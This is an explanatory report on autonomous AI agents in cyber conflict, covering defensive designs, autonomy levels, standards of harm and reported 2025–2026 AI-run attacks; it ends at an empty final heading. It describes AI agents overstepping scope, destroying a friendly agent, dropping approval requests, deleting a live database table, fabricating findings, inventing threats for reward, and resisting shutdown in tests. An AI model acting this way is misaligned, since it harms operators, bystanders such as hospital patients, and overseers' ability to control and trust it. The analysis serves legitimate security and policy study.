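# Harmful Autonomous AI Agents in Cyber Conflict

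## What is an autonomous cyber agent, and why do armed forces and companies want one?

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attack or defence steps on computer networks without a person approving each one. A defending agent might detect an intruder overnight, work out which machines the intruder has reached, disconnect them and leave a report for staff to read in the morning. An attacking agent looks for a way into somebody else's network and pursues an objective there. In both cases, the person or organisation that sets the task is called the operator and ought to stay in charge of the agent.

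Commercial software already does part of the work of guarding a network. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company whose small security team relies on Microsoft's Defender software for the first five minutes of a serious incident. When a malicious file ran on a company computer, Defender began to isolate the computer 116 seconds after detecting the activity and finished 12 seconds later, according to CyberExperts (2026). The intrusion did not spread. Microsoft sells the product and picked the example, so the case is weak evidence of how often fast isolation works. Microsoft also puts the software's precision at 99%, which would still mean that about one in every hundred isolations is wrong.

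Defender is a borderline case because it applies one prepared response once its confidence passes a threshold. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes this kind of automation from the autonomy of newer agents, which reason about their approach, change strategy as they go and handle a wider range of tasks with little instruction.

Autonomous cyber agents operate in cyber conflict, which covers hostile activity on computer networks and the effort to resist it. Hostile activity includes espionage (copying secrets), sabotage (disrupting data, machines or the physical equipment they control) and crime (mostly theft and extortion). Defence ranges from repairing software to expelling an intruder. Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and on an exploit, which is a program or method that uses the flaw.

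This report also uses three terms from AI. A language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write code and, with the right tools attached, operate a computer. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that earn a high score more likely. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

### The agent's cycle

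Between 2016 and 2019 a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries worked out a common design for a defending agent, so that versions built by different nations could work together. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe the result. Their agent lives on a single military platform, such as a vehicle or a drone, and they assume that enemy malware (hostile software) has already got in. The agent's job is to find that malware and destroy or weaken it. It does so in a repeating cycle:

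1. Observe. Sensors collect network traffic, log entries, changes to files and data about the agent's own condition.
2. Estimate the state of the network. The agent compares these readings with stored patterns of healthy and unhealthy behaviour. It can rarely see everything, so it has to infer part of the picture.
3. Choose an action. A planning component draws up possible responses from a repertoire. A selection component then ranks them by cost, speed and risk, strikes out what does not fit the situation and adds precautions.
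4. Act. The agent carries out the plan in order and checks whether each action worked and what else changed. A bad result sends it back to planning.
5. Learn. The agent compares what it achieved with what it was after and updates its stored knowledge.

Another function runs alongside the cycle and lets the agent consult other agents, a command post or a human when it cannot reach a conclusion alone.

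The operator's goal is most visible in the third step, where the selection component weighs each plan against a store of goals. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, define these goals as rules that set the agent's mission and the limits of its action. They also describe the state of the network as the distance between its current condition and the condition set by the goals. The learning step, too, may score past actions by the gap between goals and results. A mistaken goal can therefore change what the agent counts as a problem and which actions it repeats, and a badly designed reward can teach it unintended harmful habits.

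In an appendix, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott illustrate the cycle with a battlefield scenario whose events and times are invented. An agent called Blue-17 guards a device on a friendly network. It detects signs of enemy malware 0.2 seconds after the start and almost immediately asks its command post for instructions. The enemy is disrupting communications and no answer comes, so at 3 seconds Blue-17 tries to contact two neighbouring agents. At 10 seconds it stops waiting, and by 12 seconds it has blocked or diverted the malware's communications. A late reply then arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over Blue-23, disables it at 28 seconds and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself.

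Blue-17 spends most of the first 12 seconds waiting for others. The ending is harder to accept, because Blue-17 destroys a friendly agent on another device over one bad signature, although the main text of the same NATO document permits destructive actions only on the agent's own computer. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott see a danger in agents that copy themselves, and cite the Morris worm, a self-spreading program of 1988, as a case of unintended spread. They suggest that several devices should have to agree before an agent moves, and that an agent outside its intended network should delete itself. They also worry that Blue-17 might learn from experience that requests to its command post are usually fruitless, and stop making them.

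### Degrees of autonomy

Systems differ greatly in how much a person still decides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out a scale that starts with manual work, where a person performs every action and the machine at most supplies information. Higher up, under approved autonomy, the machine prepares actions but executes each one only after a person agrees to it. Under bounded autonomy, a person defines in advance a set of reversible actions with limited consequences. The machine then acts within that set while the person watches, can stop it and checks a sample afterwards. Under full autonomy, at the top of the scale, people set at most the aim and hear about actions afterwards or not at all. Practitioners describe the human in the last three arrangements as in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively.

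An autonomous cyber agent, as defined above, has at least bounded autonomy. The numbers given to these levels are less useful than they look because the scales differ. *Cybersecurity AI* has six levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, while *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has five.

The US Army is trying to move along such a scale step by step. Its Cyber Command runs, defends and attacks networks. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of its work with agents still kept a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may go on to do unsupervised. The command has also mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the command trains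 them in a closed environment, lets them onto the Army's network over time and loosens their guardrails as they improve. So far, none of the agents has strayed, according to Eubank.

A separate pilot, Project Griffin, would have agents respond to intrusions alongside a human operator and perhaps, later, alone. The Army's requirements include confidence thresholds administrators can adjust, a switch that stops pending high-level actions within seconds, and a way to undo what the agents have done (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). The same agent could therefore have different degrees of autonomy for different actions, which makes sense because a disconnected computer is easy to reconnect but deleted data may be impossible to recover.

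Offensive agents have gained autonomy faster than defensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most offensive systems built on language models operated without human approval, whereas most defensive ones kept a person in the loop and had limited power to act. This is probably partly because offensive research agents often run in sealed test environments, where mistakes do little harm, while a defensive agent's mistake on a live network can shut down a service people need.

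### The case for acting without a person

Officials and vendors most often justify these agents by the need for speed. The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, collects figures from security firms. One firm found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft came within 72 minutes. An organisation that has to wake a manager and hold a call may well respond too late. The FBI in effect advises bounded autonomy, in which organisations settle approvals beforehand, including which protections act on their own and which decisions stay with a person.

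Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked victims' data for ransom, thinks the argument from speed proves much less than its supporters want. Writing as MalwareTech (2026) in *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that attackers have used self-spreading programs since the Morris worm, long before language models, and that the defences which stop even very fast attacks do not need AI. The FBI's examples partly support his view. The protections it suggests testing include a limit on repeated requests to a customer portal and the ability to end a user's session, both of which are ordinary tools. Speed is a good reason to let some defences act automatically, but it is not enough to justify a system that chooses its own response.

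Scale may be part of the reason armed forces and companies want agents. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, expected an army brigade in a large city to meet perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre, far too many and too varied for a small number of specialists to watch or for programmers to anticipate. Companies are also short of specialists, though less severely, as QNET's small team illustrates. Eubank said that an agent could complete in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. This is a commander's anecdote about one kind of work, so it is a poor guide to how much labour agents could save in general.

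The argument most specific to armed forces is that an autonomous agent can defend a system when communications fail. Ordinary cyber defence sends data from many sensors to a central site, where analysts and powerful software decide what to do. On a battlefield, the enemy may jam the link, or a unit may keep radio silence to avoid detection. A vehicle's crew will seldom have the skill or time to fight malware, and a drone has no crew. Kott and colleagues conclude that the agent on board must be able to act alone. They acknowledge that it may disable a friendly computer or delete important data, but say commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This is a serious argument for a drone under attack, but a much weaker one for an office where the telephones work and a wrongly deleted database might be the most serious incident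 of the year.

### Agents against agents

The military researchers expected early on that defending agents would have to fight other autonomous agents. The NATO group held a workshop in Prague in 2017, and its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), called for agents that could react far faster than people, before malware could do major damage or destroy the agents themselves. Théron and Kott predicted that autonomous weapons would spread, military networks would grow too complex for human operators to follow, and enemies would respond with autonomous intelligent malware. This malware would choose its own targets inside a network, find paths to them and devise its attacks on the spot. Swarms of defending agents would have to hunt it down, and would be its first targets.

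The NATO group did not expect defending agents to be ready for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years, or until between 2029 and 2034. Kott had explained why in 2018. An agent on a real battlefield would have to learn from a handful of examples, some planted by the enemy to mislead it, on a small computer with little power. He judged this beyond the AI of the time.

Seven years after the forecast, parts of it are coming true early. AI agents already carry out portions of real attacks, and the Army has moved from research papers to small contracts. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the combined value of Project Griffin at $2.6 million. The Army also wants agents that can attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, intended mainly for offensive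 missions. Its agents would find their own way through computer systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, Wilson and Donnelly expect sustained cyber conflict between two fully autonomous sides but do not consider it a current capability. Their paper relies heavily on vendor and trade publications, so it does not settle the question, but the Army's insistence on human oversight is consistent with their view.

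### From purpose-built designs to language models

The NATO group had purpose-built agents in mind. The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were also purpose-built, and they found and repaired software flaws without human help. Engineers had to give such systems a set of actions and some model of the world in which to use them. *COHORT* (2026) compares the main types of defending agent. Scripted agents follow a fixed sequence of actions, while planning agents build a sequence from a model of the network. Agents trained by reinforcement learning discover their own tactics in simulation, but they are hard to interpret and their skills transfer badly between networks.

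A language model eases both difficulties. It can apply general knowledge from its training to an unfamiliar network, and it can give reasons for its actions in ordinary words, though these may not be the real reasons. DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, made language models part of the task, according to Wilson and Donnelly.

Researchers are still developing the older designs. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a study with a co-author at Canada's defence research agency, uses a large language model to teach a small reinforcement-learning agent. The small agent avoids some of the clumsy early exploration and needs little enough computing power to run where a large model cannot, which partly addresses Kott's worry about battlefield computers. Open-weight models are another option, because any operator, including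 an attacker, can run one on its own hardware with no link to the developer.

The change in design also changed how goals are represented. The NATO group's agent keeps its mission and limits in a separate data store. A language-model agent usually receives its task as written instructions, which reach the model as text, just like the logs, files and messages from the network.

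## What makes such a system harmful rather than a useful tool?

An agent can follow its written instructions exactly and still do great harm. In a conflict, an agent that copies an enemy's war plans is useful to the state that sent it and harmful to the enemy. Calling an agent a danger to human interests therefore means little unless we specify whose interests count. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on deliberate misuse, takes the victim's point of view. This works well for crime, where few people would defend the attacker, but badly for a war in which both sides have victims.

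### Three standards of harm

By one possible standard, an agent is harmful when it does something its operator did not want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the term "direct alignment" for an AI system that pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how this affects others. They identify three points at which direct alignment can fail: the operator may not have worked out what it wants, the operator may convey the goal badly, or the system may take the wrong actions even when the goal was conveyed well.

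Another standard is harm to people outside the conflict, such as hospital patients or a company in a neutral country. Korinek and Balwit's concept of social alignment is broader and takes account of everyone the system affects. Their example is a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its developer wants, but sharply increases political polarisation. Social alignment is hard to apply in war because the two sides have no common society whose goals an agent could serve, and hurting the enemy is often the aim. A standard that counts only harm to outsiders can be used in war, but it ignores harm to the people fighting.

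The remaining standard is the law, together with interests that all sides share. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the basic rules of humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Parties to a conflict may not target civilians, use indiscriminate weapons or make disproportionate attacks, and they must respect and protect medical services. These rules also apply to cyber operations. The protection of medical services is one of the oldest (ICRC, 2025), and it rests on a shared interest, since soldiers and civilians on either side may need a hospital.

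The attacks have continued despite agreement on the rule. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) notes a significant number of cyber operations against hospitals and other medical facilities in recent years. Humanitarian law also applies only in armed conflict, but much hostile network activity happens in peacetime, when other laws must govern it.

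### Four cases

The standards often disagree, as four invented cases illustrate:

- The spying agent. An intelligence service orders an agent to copy files from a rival's defence ministry. The agent copies those files and touches nothing else.
- The hospital attacker. A government at war orders an agent to disable the computers of an enemy hospital, and the agent does so.
- The mistaken defender. An agent guards a regional health network. It mistakes a burst of medical scans for stolen data on its way out and cuts a hospital off.
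- The stray attacker. A bank tells an agent to test the bank's own network for weaknesses. The agent breaks into another company, which nobody had mentioned.

| Case | Against the operator's intention? | Harm to outsiders? | Breach of law or shared interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying agent | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Hospital attacker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken defender | Yes | Yes | Shared interests, yes; law, perhaps |
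| Stray attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital attacker is an example of direct alignment. It does exactly what its operator ordered, and patients lose their care as a result. Making this agent more obedient or reliable would make it more harmful.

The mistaken defender does similar damage, even though its operator wanted the hospital to keep running. The agent may have misread the network traffic, or the operator may have told it to contain intruders without adding that keeping the hospital running matters more. Whether the operator broke any law probably depends on how much care the operator took.

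The spying agent is the hardest to judge. Espionage normally breaks the law of the country being spied on, but states have never agreed on a general ban, and many practise it. The judgment could change if the files included patients' records. States agree that medical services remain protected in cyberspace, but the ICRC has told a working group of states that they still need to agree on what this means for medical data.

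The stray attacker fails all three standards. It can be compared with a real event in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What can change the verdict

A small change to any of these cases can reverse the judgement. If the hospital attacker's goal were to find the same weaknesses and report them to the hospital, its skills would protect patients rather than endanger them.

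An agent's scope is the set of targets, actions and permissions its operator has authorised. The stray attacker's break-in, with exactly the same steps, would be ordinary security work if the other company had agreed to a test and the bank had put that company in scope.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a rule of thumb from national security that threat equals intent multiplied by capability. By this rule, an agent with hostile orders but no skill is hardly a threat. The rule suits the hospital attacker, but it oddly implies that the mistaken defender poses no threat, because that agent has no hostile intent. It also matters which capability increases. The mistaken defender would do less harm if it were better at recognising medical scans, and more harm if it could disconnect every hospital in the region.

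How long an agent's mistakes last depends on whether people can stop it. An agent that mistakenly disconnects a hospital causes only a nuisance if a technician can reconnect it in two minutes, but surgeons may have to cancel operations if nobody on the night shift can overrule the agent. Malware can cause this kind of trouble without AI. NotPetya, released in 2017, spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

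### Tool or threat actor?

Security specialists use the term "threat actor" for whoever conducts a hostile operation. Threat actors have always been people, such as a state's hackers or a criminal group, who use software as a tool. The Federation of American Scientists describes a disagreement over whether this will remain true. Those who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology think the threat comes from the humans who use it. Others expect AI systems to become so autonomous that one could itself be a threat actor, with its own objectives and abilities beyond human control.

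The usual explanation of how this might happen is convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps that can be useful for very different final goals. An agent that has to copy files and an agent that has to guard them would both do better with more computing power, wider access and no interruptions. A sufficiently capable system might therefore acquire these things without anyone asking it to and resist people who try to take them away.

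Researchers have found some evidence of this in controlled tests, where models with broad goals have interfered with their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists said in May 2026 that the interpretation of such results was contested. Many of the tests used artificial settings or prompts that heavily stressed a goal, and critics distinguish what a model can do under those conditions from what it is likely to do unprompted in ordinary use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also describes the evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal.

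The spying agent and the hospital attacker are clearly tools, and the mistaken defender is a faulty one. The stray attacker is harder to place, since the bank supplied the agent and the general task but nobody chose the victim. The distinction matters because a victim can threaten a hostile government with sanctions or prosecute a criminal, but neither response would deter software. If a system is acting without direction, the urgent task is to contact its operator and developer, find where it is running, and stop it.

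### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

Neither reading of the stray attacker explains how it became dangerous. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous. This can happen before or after deployment, and the cause can be someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, or a change the system makes to itself. The table gives a hypothetical cyber example of each of the eight resulting classes.

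| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A criminal group builds an agent to extort money from companies. | An intruder takes over a company's defending agent and gives it hostile orders. |
| By mistake | Developers reward an agent for each threat it reports, and it learns to invent threats. | An operator gives a vague order, and the agent shuts down a service that people need. |
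| Environment | A defender captures an agent from an enemy network and prepares to use it without knowing what it will do. | A hardware fault corrupts the agent's list of networks it must leave alone. |
| The system itself | An agent that improves itself in a laboratory begins to seek access to more computers. | An agent learns on the battlefield that its command post rarely answers, and stops asking for approval. |

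The invented threats are a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The agent that stops asking for approval is based on a worry the NATO researchers had about their imaginary agent, Blue-17. Yampolskiy's own examples for the environment before deployment include an AI that someone extracts from an extraterrestrial signal. A captured enemy agent is a more ordinary example of the same problem, because its new owner also has a complete system whose nature is unknown.

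The classes are useful because they call for different precautions. Careful testing may catch the agent that invents threats, but it won't stop the intruder who arrives a year later. But Yampolskiy accepts that most of the problems he lists could fit several classes, and that before and after deployment are hard to tell apart in a system that keeps improving itself. The stray attacker, for example, might belong under mistakes if the bank forgot to set limits, or under the system itself if the agent came to disregard them.

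Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, later cut the scheme to four classes by keeping only deliberate acts and mistakes. They admit that even this choice can depend on the ethical perspective of whoever is sorting. In the original paper's example, an AI that the Islamic State built correctly to enforce its religious law would seem malevolent in the West, just as one that the West built correctly to enforce liberal democracy would seem malevolent to the Islamic State. A taxonomy of causes can explain how an agent came to attack a hospital, but judging the attack wrong requires one of the standards of harm.

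The line between tool and actor is also unclear in a more recent classification. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 documents and recorded whether each attributed the risk to a human or an AI. In 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between the two. They add that existing taxonomies rarely explain how such interactions work. An agent with a vague order and the freedom to interpret it is a case of this kind.

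### Is malice the greatest danger?

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argue that systems built to inflict harm could be a much more serious problem than systems with accidental flaws. They list many groups that might want one, including armed forces, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, and even unethical AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding.

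The main argument, from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, is that a malicious designer can deliberately include every flaw that might otherwise arise by accident. He therefore concludes that deliberately malevolent systems are the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He also thinks this answers sceptics who dismiss the dangers of AI as side effects that good engineering may avoid, because an engineer may want the system to be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) argues that a safety mechanism does not count as working unless it can resist malevolent people.

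That lesson is sound, but the argument for it proves less than Yampolskiy claims. It shows only that the worst deliberate system could be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. Whether malice will cause more harm overall also depends on how often each kind of system appears and how much damage its makers want. Most attackers have reasons to limit the damage. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a state does not want its malware to spread to its own ministries.

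Pistono and Yampolskiy concede that an AI need not be hostile to humanity to cause great harm; neutrality to human needs is enough. A defensive agent, for example, can mistakenly harm patients because their treatment has no weight in its decision.

According to normal accident theory, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI, serious failures are a natural product of systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Several small faults can combine into a large one even when nobody is negligent or malicious. This could plausibly happen in a hospital, where the laboratory, pharmacy and ambulance service may all rely on the connection that the agent cuts. Researchers in a rival, more hopeful school of thought study organisations such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which run hazardous systems safely for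 long periods by checking constantly and being willing to stop work when something looks wrong. These habits are harder to keep up when agents act in seconds across networks belonging to many organisations.

Experts consider deliberate attacks using AI only slightly more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave a 21% chance that cyberattacks and weapons using AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave about a 17% chance for misalignment, a lasting difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators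 intend. These figures are beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks. The small gap gives little support to the idea that malice deserves most of the attention.

### Does an AI have goals?

One of the 24 risks in the same survey was titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and some experts raised the more basic objection that an AI has no goals. One wrote that harm comes from the human values imprinted into a model. Another thought that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create goals for themselves.

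An expert on the other side thought this view of agency was far too human-centred, citing a story then circulating on social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent had presumably made a checklist for a larger task that a person had set, and deleting the table served an item on the list. The expert considered that item the AI's goal and thought it conflicted with a human one, even though the AI had not arrived at it as a person would.

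Observing behaviour does not easily settle the matter. On one definition, a system is goal-directed towards some outcome to the extent that its decisions match what a system trying to maximise that outcome would do. A mouse in a maze that keeps heading for the cheese scores highly, while a mouse that wanders at random does not. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find several problems with this:

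- The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the same route through the maze fits all three. The stray attacker raises the same difficulty. "Find weaknesses in the bank", "find weaknesses anywhere" and "produce an impressive report" predict the same behaviour until the agent reaches the edge of the bank's network.
- If every route leads to the same result, wandering at random is as good as any plan, so behaviour reveals nothing about the goal.
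- The calculation assumes a single agent in a passive environment. Once two agents respond to each other, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable. In cyber conflict, attackers and defenders respond to each other all the time.

Researchers can instead look for goals inside the model by training a second program to recognise the internal patterns of goal-directed systems. This avoids some of the trouble with defining optimal behaviour, but researchers must still say where one goal ends and a slightly different one begins. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is available. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that biologists can safely assume an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but nobody has a comparable list for language models or knows whether one should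 exist.

People can judge whether an autonomous agent is harmful without a theory of what goes on inside it. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which is often true of a robot but rarely of a rock. A goal can likewise be a short description of an agent's behaviour that helps people predict its next actions. As a working definition, an autonomous cyber agent is harmful by a given standard if the actions it takes, or is likely to take given its abilities, scope and supervision, cause damage that the standard rules out.

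Both camps in the survey can apply this definition to the deleted table. The company wanted to keep its data and the agent destroyed it, so the agent was harmful judged by its operator's intention, regardless of what, if anything, was going on inside the agent.

The words "is likely to take" are hard to apply because they require a prediction, which brings back the dispute over goals. An agent with a stable goal that conflicts with its operator's may repeat the harm in new situations and work around attempts to correct it, whereas one that has only picked up bad habits from its training may fail in more scattered ways that are easier to fix one at a time. Good conduct so far is weak evidence either way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a capable system with the wrong objective may still appear competent and helpful,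 because appearing so serves that objective.

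## How far have attackers already handed their operations to AI agents?

The simplest way for an agent to get a harmful goal is for a person to give it one. Like the invented hospital attacker, the agent can then do harm by carrying out an order, even if its training went as intended and it understood its instructions correctly.

Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies and government agencies reported a series of attacks that used AI agents. In the first, people still approved the agent's main steps. A year later, Google reported a system that found flaws and used them to break in without human direction, although people had built and launched it.

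### Espionage under supervision

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. The group relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added software that connected the agent to hacking tools and helped it carry out long operations. Most of the parts were commercial or open-source, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

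Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets, reviewed the agent's findings and approved further action. They stepped in at four to six critical points in each hacking attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google*. The percentage measures how much work the agent did, which is easy to mistake for how much control it had. Choosing which government agency to attack takes a person a moment but may matter more than hours of the agent's routine work.

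The agent also hampered the operation by sometimes overstating its findings or fabricating data. Acting on a fabricated result would waste the attackers' time and risk discovery, so they had good reason to keep checking its work.

A few of the attempts succeeded, but IAPS describes the operation's impact as unknown. The agent exploited ordinary lapses, such as unpatched software, and did not defeat strong defences.

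### From assistant to operator

Other attackers used AI more as an assistant. Over 2025 and 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. The tools surveyed hundreds of servers and sped up exploit development, but the person directed every stage, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

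In late April 2026, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, still described attackers as using AI mainly for scale, speed and sophistication. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread.

Two weeks later Google announced the first case it had found of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals were planning a large operation against users of a popular administration tool. Fortune (2026) reported that Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage, but Google wrote more cautiously in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. AI helped develop the exploit, but people still planned how to use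 it.

By September, Google was describing agents that ran much more of an operation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that attackers had used agents earlier in the year to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. SiliconANGLE reported that the attackers gave the initial instructions and the agents then handled technical problems without an operator. Google said at the time that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

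A campaign in late August affected far more victims, hitting hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. At one of them, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, the security company that tracked the campaign, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. They also used models to help compile lists of targets, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). It is less clear how many decisions the attackers left to AI.

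*Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in mid-September that an autonomous agent had probed a Spanish company and then accessed its files and data. Investigators were still examining the case, so it adds little evidence about how much the agent did alone.

### Symantec's captured instructions

On 21 October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to run an entire criminal campaign. The agent was designed to run on other people's AI models without paying for them. Symantec's researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 it captured the agent's full instructions.

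The instructions let the agent take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and gave it about 74 tools. Its task was to find targets, break in, steal login details and databases, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work," the researchers wrote, as quoted in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026).

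The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so Symantec recorded only a plan for an attack. The figure of 100,000 is a limit the designer set, and it doesn't show how many actions the agent could complete. The decoy also received more than 127,000 outside requests, but that total includes all the traffic it attracted, so it doesn't measure this agent's attacks or victims. The find is good evidence of what criminals want to delegate to agents, but much weaker evidence of what those agents can finish.

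### The system Google found

Google's next quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on 16 November under the heading "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Investigators had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that combined several AI agents and language models. It used newly published software patches to build attacks on websites that had not yet installed them, and launched those attacks without human approval.

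*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, made a narrower claim to Information Age, calling it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access.

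The narrower description, which covers only getting into a network, is safer. An intruder still has to find something worth taking and remove it. The server also held data from victims and programs for exploring networks after a break-in, but their presence does not prove that an agent did that work too. Somebody had to assemble the system and connect it to the models, and a note in its settings described the work as a "pilot".

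The harm is hard to measure. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the victims' data suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Comments in Russian suggest that the operator speaks Russian. Google did not name a group or state, so it is unclear whether any government was responsible for the attack.

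According to the same press coverage, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is large, but it does not measure the work of AI agents. The count includes flaws that people found by hand, August is a single month, and investigators may be getting better at noticing such attacks. Exploit_agent did not contribute to the increase, because it targeted flaws for which software makers had already released patches. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws.

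Google also found agents doing individual stages of other intrusions, including one against an American aerospace organisation. Many of these agents began as open-source tools for testing a company's security with its permission. Three days before the report, the FBI had warned about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

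### Attacks on Swiss infrastructure

The Swiss government announced its first cases of AI-assisted cyberattacks on 24 November 2026. Two days later Florian Schütz, the director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there had been five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Two of those three succeeded, but nobody reported a major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Schütz did not name the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

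The first notice, the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, had described every attack the agency then knew of as successful. The agency has not explained the change. Perhaps a victim reported a failed attack after the notice came out.

It is also unclear how much the agents did alone. The NCSC wrote in its notice that the attackers had acted "with the assistance of an AI agent", which could describe anything from the Mexican break-ins to exploit_agent. The agency named ARTEX and one similar tool as examples of what is available online, but did not link either to the five cases. The Swiss cases show that attackers using agents have broken into infrastructure operators, but not that the agents worked unsupervised.

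Italy's national incident response team and Britain's cybersecurity agency also published warnings the same week. The Italian team described cases it had observed first-hand, in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours and worked in parallel without human input. The British agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these attacks had temporarily taken down online services, and others had given the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents.

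### What investigators get to see

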